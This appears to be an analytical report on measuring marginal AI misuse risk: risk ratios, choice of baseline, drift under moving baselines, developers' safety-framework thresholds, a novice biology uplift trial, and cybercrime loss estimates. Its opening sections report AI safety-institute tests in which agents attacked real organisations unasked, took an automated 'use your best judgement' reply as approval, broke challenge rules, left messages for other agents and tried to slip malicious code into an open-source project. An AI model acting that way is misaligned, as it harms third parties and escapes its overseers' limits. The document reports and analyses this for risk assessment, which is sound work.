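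The risk ratio of 4.6 between the two newer models depends on both disposition and capability, because the rate of completed attacks is the chance that a model tries one multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. A model that tries in 30% of runs and nearly always succeeds would have about the same rate as a model with less ability but a worse disposition, which always tries and succeeds 30% of the time.

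Test conditions also affected the rate. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. When AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

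Other tests rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI says Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation in which Astra committed 34 serious violations in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 by Sol. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often, so a model can behave better on average and worse in one particular way. Astra's rate of serious violations in the simulation was low, at about one in 1,600 tasks, but at that rate a million tasks would lead to around 630 serious violations.

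AISI also saw unrequested attacks on real targets. In July 2026, it ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models that had access to the live internet. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Two actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. This gives the following breakdown.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
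|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort to get malicious code into an open-source project. The runs are therefore much weaker evidence about the underlying rate than nine unconnected runs would be, and repeating the test could easily give a very different number.

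The set-up also encouraged the behavior. AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, and an error in some prompts led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed systems that were off limits but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison thought that, with open internet access and no classifiers, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". AISI accepts that its choices contributed, but notes that some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A human reviewer refused the malicious code, so these attempts didn't become harm events.

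A forecaster can't assume that models try to break rules steadily more often as they become more capable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to break the rules of AISI's cyber tests in 14.1% of runs, the newer GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%, although it was among the most capable. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. Forecasters can use a rise in capability scores to estimate roughly how much more often attacks will succeed, but they need separate tests, run under conditions close to actual use, to estimate how often a model will start one.

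### Lowering the skill that an attack requires

When people carry out the attacks, the number of attempts is the number of attackers multiplied by the average number of attempts each one makes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated these two numbers separately in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The cybersecurity experts they consulted disagreed much more about AI's effect on quantities such as the number of attackers than about its effect on the probability that an attack succeeds.

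AI could add attackers by lowering the skill an attack requires. The shift calculation applies here too, with a person's skill as the outcome and the required skill as the threshold. If skill is normally distributed, the number of people capable of the attack changes as follows.

| Skill required (standard deviations above the mean) | Capable share | Capable people among 100,000 | Ratio to the row above |
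|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.135% | 135 | – |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 621 | 4.6 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 2,275 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6,681 | 2.9 |

The first half-step adds 486 people, and the third adds about 4,400. As before, the ratio depends on the shape of the skill distribution's tail. If the tail were exponential, each half-step would multiply the number of capable people by only 1.65. Nobody has measured how the skills needed for serious attacks are distributed among the most able few in every 100,000 people.

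Hardly any of the 621 people will want to attack anyone, but this doesn't affect the ratio if intent is unrelated to skill. Suppose 100 people in a country want to carry out a particular attack. If it requires skill three standard deviations above the mean, there is a 13% chance that at least one of them is capable of it. Lowering the requirement to 2.5 standard deviations raises the chance to 46%.

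But intent and skill are probably related. Someone who has spent ten years becoming a virologist has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd. If the 135 people who were already capable are a tenth as likely to want to attack as the 486 newcomers, the number of capable people with bad intentions rises 37-fold, compared with 4.6-fold if both groups are equally likely. However, a person who badly wants to do harm may already have learned how. If the newcomers are a tenth as likely to want to attack as the original 135, the number rises by only 36%. An easier attack might also tempt people who would never have considered a hard one.

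A shortage of money or equipment that affects everyone equally lowers the number of attacks but does not change the ratio. In biology, though, people who already have the skill often work in a laboratory, while most newcomers would have to find one. The number of people able to attempt an attack would therefore rise by less than the table shows. Cyberattacks need little equipment, so skill is more likely to be the main limit.

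The table also assumes that a model helps everyone equally. As with the ransomware outages, the same average gain has a much larger effect far from the mean if it is concentrated in a few people. If the model helped one person in five by 2.5 standard deviations and the rest not at all, about 6,300 people among 100,000 would be capable, compared with 621 if everyone gained equally. If it helped only beginners, the number of capable people might not rise at all.

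Expert forecasts suggest that factors other than skill matter a great deal. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey on the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe with more than 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. The median estimate among biologists was 0.3%, rising to 2.3% in a scenario where AI could help 10% of non-experts make an influenza virus and also helped with attack plans and materials. Among superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, it rose from 0.38% to 3%. Both increases are roughly eightfold, but the number of capable people would have risen about 70-fold if only one person in 700 had been capable before. The difference would make sense if the forecasters thought that few of the newly capable people would ever attack, or that few of their attacks would be catastrophic. These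 forecasts are opinions about a hypothetical case, so they can't show whether AI actually gives novices the skill.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on that question comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety classifiers.

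The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type laboratories routinely use to deliver genes. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI making it about two and a half times as high.

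Other results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis was unplanned, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

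With so few completions, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. An 80% chance of detecting a real 1.4-fold rise from 6.6% would require roughly 1,600 people in each group. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference.

The skill model gives a rough idea of what these numbers would mean for a harder task. A success rate of 6.6% means that the required skill is 1.5 standard deviations above the average participant's. In a combined analysis of the three core tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A ratio of 1.32 corresponds to lowering the requirement by about 0.15 standard deviations, and the top of the interval corresponds to about half a standard deviation, the same as one step in the table. On a task that only 0.135% of people could do unaided, the same shifts would give risk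 ratios of about 1.6 and 4.5. The trial therefore doesn't rule out the 4.6-fold rise in the example, but it suggests that these models probably had a smaller effect.

This conversion depends on the normal distribution and on the AI helping everyone equally. The trial provides little evidence on whether the AI helped participants equally. Hong and colleagues found no group that clearly benefited more, but they could check this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the other tasks. Greater use of the models did not predict success. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to choose. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

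The trial also gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts within the eight weeks. It measured how much AI helps when resources are not an obstacle, and did not measure intent. A person working alone would first have to find the equipment and materials, and a model might help with that more or less than it helped in the laboratory.

The UK government has described the evidence more confidently. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 statement from the science ministry, DSIT, says AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". Some of AISI's supporting evidence is about writing laboratory protocols, which is easier for a model than helping a beginner carry one out. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with only the internet completed the core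 tasks about as often as people with AI, so at least this work was already within reach of a few novices. These results apply to mid-2025 models, and newer ones may well help more, particularly if they make fewer mistakes choosing DNA fragments and reagents.

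## Which baseline the increase is measured against

In the break-in case, criminals succeeded 5% of the time just before the new AI model came out and 6% of the time afterwards, an increase of one percentage point. The developer could instead compare the 6% with the same criminals' success rate without any AI, or with the developer's previous model. The number of break-ins would be the same, but the reported increase could be several times as large.

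*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four baselines for an AI model: human performance, the technology of an earlier date, the developer's previous model, and a competitor's model. A fifth option is everything now available. The table applies all five baselines to 1,000 break-in attempts a year, using invented success rates.

| Baseline | Success rate at the baseline | Extra break-ins with the new model | Risk ratio |
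|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI or special software | 1% | 50 | 6 |
| Tools available in 2021 | 2% | 40 | 3 |
| The developer's previous model | 4% | 20 | 1.5 |
| The strongest competitor's model | 4.8% | 12 | 1.25 |
| Everything available just before the release | 5% | 10 | 1.2 |

The last row will always show the smallest increase, because attackers who can use every kind of tool do at least as well as attackers limited to one kind.

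*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A *pre-AI baseline* excludes modern AI systems, while a *post-AI baseline* includes the already available models that enable the most risk. The paper's example of a pre-AI baseline is the technology of 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, so even the cutoff for "pre-AI" can move later over time.

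The choice of baseline also makes a large difference in real data. Anterola and colleagues collect results from trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people with biological protocols. Claude Opus 4 raised scores to 1.82 times the level without a model, and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times, just short of the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.5 therefore nearly doubled scores compared with no model, but raised them only about 8% compared with Opus 4. The trials were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the 8% difference may be noise.

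A comparison with humans can also mean either comparing a model's score with a person's or measuring how much better a person does with the model than without it. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, makes the first kind of comparison, with experts scoring about 22% and GPT-5.5 about 52%. The second kind is what matters for misuse, because a novice might be unable to act on excellent advice.

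### Baselines in current safety frameworks

For biological and chemical risk, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its misuse thresholds by the harm a model would add "relative to a baseline without generative AI". Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons names no baseline. It covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons. The next table summarises the thresholds in three areas.

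| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 | No baseline | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | No generative AI | No generative AI | Historical rates of progress |
| Anthropic | No baseline | No threshold | Progress expected without significant help from AI |

Anterola and colleagues compared this wording in July 2026, using version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind had already published version 3.1 in April, which keeps the same baseline. OpenAI plans to rewrite its framework, which may change its wording.

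OpenAI measures the increase against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and the two baselines can give different answers. Companies sell more laboratory work as a service now than they did in 2021, which would help a novice even without generative AI. Comparing someone who has a model and today's services with someone who has only 2021 tools would credit the model with some of that help. The 2021 baseline is also hard to recreate in a trial, because nobody can give a control group that year's internet now that search engines answer questions with AI.

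OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend only on what a model can do, so they don't change as other models improve. But a model can cross one without adding risk if attackers already have equally good tools.

### Drift under a moving baseline

A post-AI baseline rises as developers release better models, so each new model is compared with a higher level of risk. Alaga and Chen warn that each model could then appear to add little risk while the combined risk became unacceptable.

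Suppose a regulator allows any model that keeps break-ins below 1.5 times the level just before its release. A developer releases ten models, and each raises the number of break-ins by 10%, well within the limit. Together, they raise break-ins from 50 a year to 130, or 2.6 times the original level (1.1^10). If the regulator had measured every model against the original 50, the fifth would have failed, because break-ins would have reached 1.6 times the original level.

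A single model that caused the whole rise would also have failed, so the rule favours developers who split a large gain into small steps. Ten models, each exactly at the limit, could together raise the rate of a rare event 58-fold. The steps can follow each other quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview within 134 days. A limit on the increase per year would remove the advantage of small steps, but the total increase could still grow indefinitely.

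A moving baseline can drift upwards when the regulator allows each new system to add some risk. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that prevents this, known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The baseline still moves with current technology, but the highest permitted risk ratio is 1, so even ten new systems in a row can't raise the risk.

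Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, because current policies are inconsistent about this. They also recommend that developers publish more about the factors behind their risk estimates and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. This preparation matters most if the baseline moves, because no single release would then trigger a warning.

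### What one developer can change

The best argument for a post-AI baseline is that a developer controls only the difference its own model makes. If the developer of the tenth model in the example withheld it, break-ins would fall from 130 a year to 118. Against the original level, the model would appear to add 80 break-ins a year, but withholding it would prevent only 12. The developer would have to weigh those 12 against everything ordinary users, including defenders, would lose.

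A pre-AI baseline also becomes less useful for comparing models once most of them have passed the threshold, because a developer can then learn little from it about which ones need extra protection. Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers significant help to groups such as expert-backed teams. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that on a literal reading "many models already" provide such help, though it added that this reading doesn't match the risks its policy is meant to address.

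Every developer can make the same argument about marginal risk, and all of them can be right while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose two equally capable models are available without safeguards, and criminals can use either one to raise their success rate from 5% to 6%. Having both doesn't help them any further. If one developer withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to the other, so the marginal risk of each model is zero. The marginal risks therefore add up to zero, even though the two models together cause ten extra break-ins a year.

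Williams and colleagues discuss a similar problem in law. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because if liability depended only on whether the harm would have happened without one particular company, all of them could escape it.

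A project's marginal risk can shrink as the risk from other projects grows. If an AI project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and no others are running, starting it adds 20 percentage points to the total risk. If nine such projects are already running and their risks are independent, the total is already 87%, and a tenth raises it to 89%. The tenth project is as dangerous as the first, but its developer could report a marginal risk of less than three percentage points.

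So developers need the marginal figure to decide about their own models, but they can't tell from it whether the total is acceptable. Governments, or developers acting together, would have to judge the total against a fixed baseline.

### Clauses on competitors' models

Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

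OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic had a similar clause in version 2.2 of its policy, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The policy that has since replaced that version describes safety as "a collective action problem".

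Under its April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models before releasing its own. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google DeepMind thus uses both types of baseline. It compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached a dangerous level, then considers competitors' models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI does much the same in biology. Defining the threshold against a world without generative AI doesn't prevent drift if a developer can weaken the safeguards required at that threshold whenever a competitor weakens its own.

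Meta's 2025 framework went further. A model met Meta's critical threshold only if a specified threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this test would exclude both of the interchangeable models in the break-in example, because criminals could use the other one. Williams and colleagues note that it's unclear how Meta applies the test.

Lowering a company's safeguards leaves the overall risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals already know about the competitor's less protected model and can easily switch to it. The two models must also be no more useful together than separately. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions generally hold. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 break-in attempts each year use a competitor's unprotected model and succeed 6% of the time. The other 700 use the company's well-protected model and succeed 5% of the time. That makes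 53 break-ins a year. If the company drops its safeguards and all 1,000 attempts succeed 6% of the time, the number rises to 60, even though an equally capable model was already available.

Other kinds of harm depend more directly on the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional people, so it makes little sense to compare its risks with a competitor's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

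The comparison is also hard to make accurately. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it hadn't yet established whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company will usually know even less about a competitor's model. It may have to rely on published test results that aren't comparable with its own, and it can't see all of the competitor's safeguards. Under competitive pressure, it will be more tempted to overestimate the other model's ability or underestimate its safeguards, and either mistake will lead it to lower its own safeguards without good reason.

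Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall even if every comparison were accurate. One careless developer could cause a sudden drop as others lowered their safeguards to match, or many companies could each make a small, defensible reduction without anyone noticing the total. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer keeps it from becoming the weakest, but the weakest developer's safeguards still determine how far OpenAI may lower its own.

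### Percentage points instead of ratios

Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold in which the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage "must not increase by more than Y percentage points". This limits the absolute increase in risk. An absolute limit is useful because it concerns the extra events people suffer, and their number can't be calculated from a risk ratio alone.

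An absolute limit also gets stricter in percentage terms as risk grows. In the ten-release example, the first model adds 5 break-ins a year and the tenth adds almost 12, although each raises the total by 10%. If the regulator allowed each release to add no more than ten break-ins a year, the first eight models would pass and the ninth would fail.

That would still be too late if the regulator cared about the total, because break-ins would already have risen from 50 to 107 a year. If the regulator instead allowed a total of ten break-ins a year above the original 50, the second model would fail. An absolute limit therefore slows the drift, but preventing it requires measuring increases from a fixed baseline.

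The limits that Koessler and colleagues cite from other industries apply to total risk, so they need no baseline. The UK nuclear limit is 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. Doubling a risk of 1 in a million leaves it at a fiftieth of that limit, while raising a risk of 8 in 100,000 by half takes it over. AI developers can't yet apply such a limit with much confidence, because ratios from trials are easier to get than the underlying probabilities.

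### Baselines for the rate of AI progress

All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, where the baseline is a rate of progress. Google DeepMind's threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI's highest threshold includes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

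Anthropic's threshold is a rate of progress double what the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research, if automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Doubling the rate in this sense squares the annual growth factor of a quantity that grows exponentially. If computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

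The size of the increase can depend on whether the baseline is the historical rate of progress or the rate expected without AI. Suppose chips became scarce and human researchers alone would have made only half as much progress as before, but AI assistance kept progress at its old pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as expected without AI, but no faster than in the past. This would count as an increase under Anthropic's baseline but not under Google DeepMind's. However, nobody can observe the rate without AI, so Anthropic has to estimate it.

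Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds can imply the same amount of extra progress. Anthropic's threshold, double the normal rate for a year, produces 12 extra months of progress. OpenAI's, five times the normal rate for several months, also produces 12 if "several" means three, because each month adds four. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires twice as much extra progress. The comparison also assumes that both companies use the same normal rate.

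They test their proposal on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the capability index. The fixed trend is the rate of gain between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or about 16 points a year. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. Claude Opus 4.6 came 73 days later and scored 152, and Mythos Preview came 61 days after that and scored 161. The table compares the gains, with the last row added here for contrast.

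| Mythos Preview's gain over | Points per year | Reference rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | Fixed earlier trend: 16 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (meets the three-month condition) | 44 | Fixed earlier trend: 16 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | Gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6: 35 | 1.5 |

Mythos Preview doesn't reach the limit of 5 on any of these measures. It would have needed a score of about 175 to do so under the three-month condition. The size of the increase depends considerably on the baseline, since progress was more than three times as fast as in 2024 but only about one and a half times as fast as just before.

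These ratios are rough because Anterola and colleagues extracted the scores from the PDF of Anthropic's system card, apparently by reading them off a chart, and they warn that the scores are imprecise. If Opus 4.6's true score were one point higher or lower, the ratio of 1.5 would become 1.2 or 2.0. The ratio of 3.3 would change proportionally less, to 2.9 or 3.7, and the three-month ratio wouldn't change, because it doesn't use that score. Comparing two short, recent periods is therefore noisier as well as more lenient.

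Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed reference period because a moving one could hide a continuous acceleration. If the rate of progress rose by half with every release, comparing each release with the previous one would always give a ratio of 1.5, even though after four increases the rate would be just over five times its starting value.

A high ratio wouldn't prove that AI caused the acceleration, because a company might have bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether research inputs also departed from their trend. They add that faster progress may warrant more safety measures whatever its cause, since defenders would have less time to adapt. Their measure also covers only past progress. Mythos Preview's gain happened before the model was available to help with research, so any acceleration it causes would appear only in later models.

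### Fixed and moving reference periods for marine heatwaves

Oceanographers face the same choice when they count marine heatwaves. They commonly define one as at least five days in a row when the sea is warmer than the 90th percentile for that time of year. They calculate that percentile from a reference period, often 30 years long. Some keep the period fixed, while others move it forward as the climate warms.

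If the baseline period is fixed, heatwaves become steadily more common as the average temperature rises. Suppose that temperatures for a given time of year are normally distributed. If the average rises by one standard deviation, 39% of days exceed the level that only 10% exceeded before. If it rises by two, 76% of days do, and the sea is in a heatwave for much of the year. A fixed baseline is the relevant one for a coral reef that can't adapt quickly, because its tolerance for heat stays roughly the same while the average rises.

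If researchers kept moving the baseline period to match the current climate, the share would stay at 10%. They could then study how unusual a particular spell was for today's conditions, which helps to detect a temporary disturbance or warn a fishery that has already adjusted to warmer water. But they couldn't use the number of heatwaves to track long-term warming, because the moving baseline would have removed that warming from the count.

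A moving period usually covers past years, so it lags behind the climate. If the sea warms by 0.2°C a decade, the average of the last 30 years is about 0.3°C below the current average. With a standard deviation of 0.5°C, roughly 22% of days would exceed the top-tenth level. That share would stay the same while the warming remained steady and would rise only if the warming sped up. Similarly, if AI progress were steady, a developer that always compared its newest model with those of the past few years would find about the same gain each time, however far the models had moved from the pre-AI baseline.

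## Estimating the baseline from few and changing records

The break-in case started with a known 1,000 attempts a year and a known success rate of 5%. Real records seldom contain either number, because nobody has a list of attempts, many victims never report, and agencies change what they record. To estimate a baseline, researchers have to define the event, find the exposure (the attempts, people or years in which it could have happened), count the events, correct for missing reports, model the trend and state how far off the result could be. There is enough data on cybercrime to follow all of these steps, but almost none on large biological attacks.

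### Counting cybercrime

*‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) quotes a US Government Accountability Office official who says the government has no common definition of scams and no overall estimate of the money lost to them. The definition makes a large difference to the total. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives losses of $20.9 billion for 2025, of which about 85% came from online fraud, such as fake investments. Without it, the total would be $3.2 billion.

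*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) counts both attacks on computers and crimes, such as fraud, that technology makes easier. It includes fraud partly because criminals often steal personal data to defraud people with it later.

The next step is to find the exposure. In a 2025 UK government survey that Lukosiute and colleagues use, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files. So about 7% of businesses had at least one harm event. But Lukosiute and colleagues roughly estimate that the businesses that noticed attacks had around 20 each. If each harmed business had one harmful attack, the chance of harm per attack was about 0.8%. A forecaster who multiplied the number of attacks by 7% would predict more than eight times too many harm events. The true chance per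 attack is even lower, because businesses don't notice every attack their software blocks.

The count also depends on the harm threshold. Only about 256,000 of the complaints the FBI's centre received in 2024 involved an actual loss of money. Counting only those raises the average loss from $19,000 to about $65,000.

To correct for missing reports, researchers divide the recorded number by the share of events that people report:

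actual events = recorded events / share recorded

A former head of the FBI's centre estimated that 10% to 12% of victims complain. Using the lower figure, Lukosiute and colleagues scale the $16.6 billion in losses reported in 2024 up to $166 billion, then multiply by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to American GDP, to get about $630 billion worldwide. If victims reported 90% of losses, the same method would give $70 billion.

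The 10% figure is a share of victims, though, and people who lose more are probably more likely to report. If the 10% who report suffer 40% of the losses, the right multiplier for reported dollar losses is 2.5 instead of 10.

### How the $500 billion estimate was built

Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys to complaints because random surveys of people or businesses also reach victims who never told the authorities. Their worldwide estimate of $500 billion a year has three parts.

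For businesses, the estimate multiplies the 43% and the 16% by £8,260, the average cost of a harmed business's worst incident. Converted to dollars, this gives an average of $726 per business, harmed or not. The estimate then multiplies by three to allow for other incidents in the same year, by the 1.4 million British businesses with employees, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to go from the UK to the world. The product is about $176 billion, rounded to $200 billion.

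The factor of three is a guess. The business total would be about $59 billion if only the worst incident cost anything, and nearly $1.2 trillion if all 20 attacks cost as much as the worst. The average cost is also uncertain, because fewer than 80 large businesses gave cost data in the survey. If losses grow with company size, a single giant employer in the sample could change the result considerably.

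The estimate for individuals starts from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which implies an average loss of $49 per adult from six kinds of crime. It adjusts this figure for inflation, divides by 30% because the six kinds make up only about that share of cybercrime against individuals, and scales up to the American and then the world population of victims using GDP. The result is again about $200 billion. But the same report gives the share as 14% for 2024, after fake cryptocurrency investments and similar frauds had grown. Dividing by 14% would more than double the estimate for individuals, to about $450 billion.

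The remaining $100 billion is spending on defense against cyberattacks. Market researchers estimate that worldwide cybersecurity spending was between $155 billion and $244 billion in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a midpoint and count half of it, because they assume the other half pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business survey already covers.

Their 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion reflects their judgement about these assumptions. A larger survey would narrow it only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the multipliers.

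### Why published totals differ

Other organisations have published totals that differ by a factor of several hundred.

| Estimate | What it covers | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FBI's centre, 2024 | Reported losses, mostly American | 16.6 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America, 2025 | American losses, scaled up from complaints | 148 billion |
| Federal Trade Commission, 2024 | American losses from scams, including unreported ones | Close to 200 billion |
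| Surveys and spending data combined | Losses, response and defense worldwide | 500 billion |
| Prediction by a cybersecurity publisher, 2025 | The above plus lost productivity, stolen ideas and damaged reputations | 10.5 trillion |

The first and fourth rows differ about 30-fold because the fourth includes unreported crime, the rest of the world, and the costs of response and defense. The last figure comes from Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026), which describes it as compounded from $3 trillion in 2015 and $6 trillion in 2021. The figure can't show whether crime has sped up or slowed down, because its growth is assumed.

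Some high estimates measure potential losses instead of actual ones. RAND, a research organisation, published three models in 2018 with total costs between $799 billion and $22.5 trillion. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, two of them leave out the probability of an attack, and one of these counts every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third applies the share of revenue lost in a database of about 900 incidents to whole industries, although incidents are usually included in such databases because they were unusually costly.

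The $500 billion baseline is also hard to classify as pre-AI or post-AI. Anterola and colleagues use it as the level of harm without AI, but only the survey of individuals predates modern chatbots. The business survey and the spending data cover a period when criminals already had chatbots.

A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year to the central estimate, $20 billion at the bottom of the interval and $200 billion at the top. Someone who knew AI's proportional effect exactly but relied on the central estimate could therefore still overestimate the extra harm by a factor of five or underestimate it by a factor of two.

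### Separating a change from the trend

A poor estimate of the level can still give a good estimate of the change if the share of cases reported stays constant. If the FBI's centre always received a tenth of all complaints, reported losses would be far too low every year but would rise and fall with actual losses. But if the share went from 10% to 12%, reported losses would rise by 20% without any additional crime.

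Multiplying complaints by a constant doesn't remove this problem. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America's estimate rose by 25.8% in 2025. The losses reported to the FBI rose by the same percentage. The federation built its estimate on the FBI's data, so the estimate's rise isn't independent evidence that crime grew.

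Researchers also need to know how much losses would have risen without a new AI model. Losses reported to the FBI were $6.9 billion in 2021, $10.3 billion in 2022, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $16.6 billion in 2024. In 2025 they rose 26%, to $20.9 billion. If losses had kept growing at their average percentage rate since 2021, they would have reached $22.2 billion, so 2025 was 6% below that trend. If they had instead grown by the same number of dollars each year, they would have reached $19.8 billion, so 2025 was 5% above that trend. Four years of data are too few to tell which trend is right, and only the second leaves an excess that a new AI model might have caused.

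### Estimating a rate from no events

For large biological attacks, the count itself may be zero. If events occur independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so

95% upper bound on the annual rate ≈ 3/n

Suppose no biological attack in the past 50 years has killed more than 50 people. The bound is then 3/50, or 6% a year. The 0.3% limit in the chatbot test came from the same rule.

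A record with no events puts an upper bound on the annual rate but doesn't show how far below it the true rate lies. Fifty years without an event are compatible with a true rate of 3% a year or one in a million. Researchers would need 1,000 such years to lower the bound to 0.3% a year, the median estimate biologists gave for a much larger catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

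Even this weak bound assumes that conditions have stayed the same. If laboratory services and AI models changed the risk five years ago, only the last five years are relevant, and the bound is 0.6 events a year. The count of zero events also depends on the harm threshold. Lowering the threshold to one death would add the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States.

### Expert estimates

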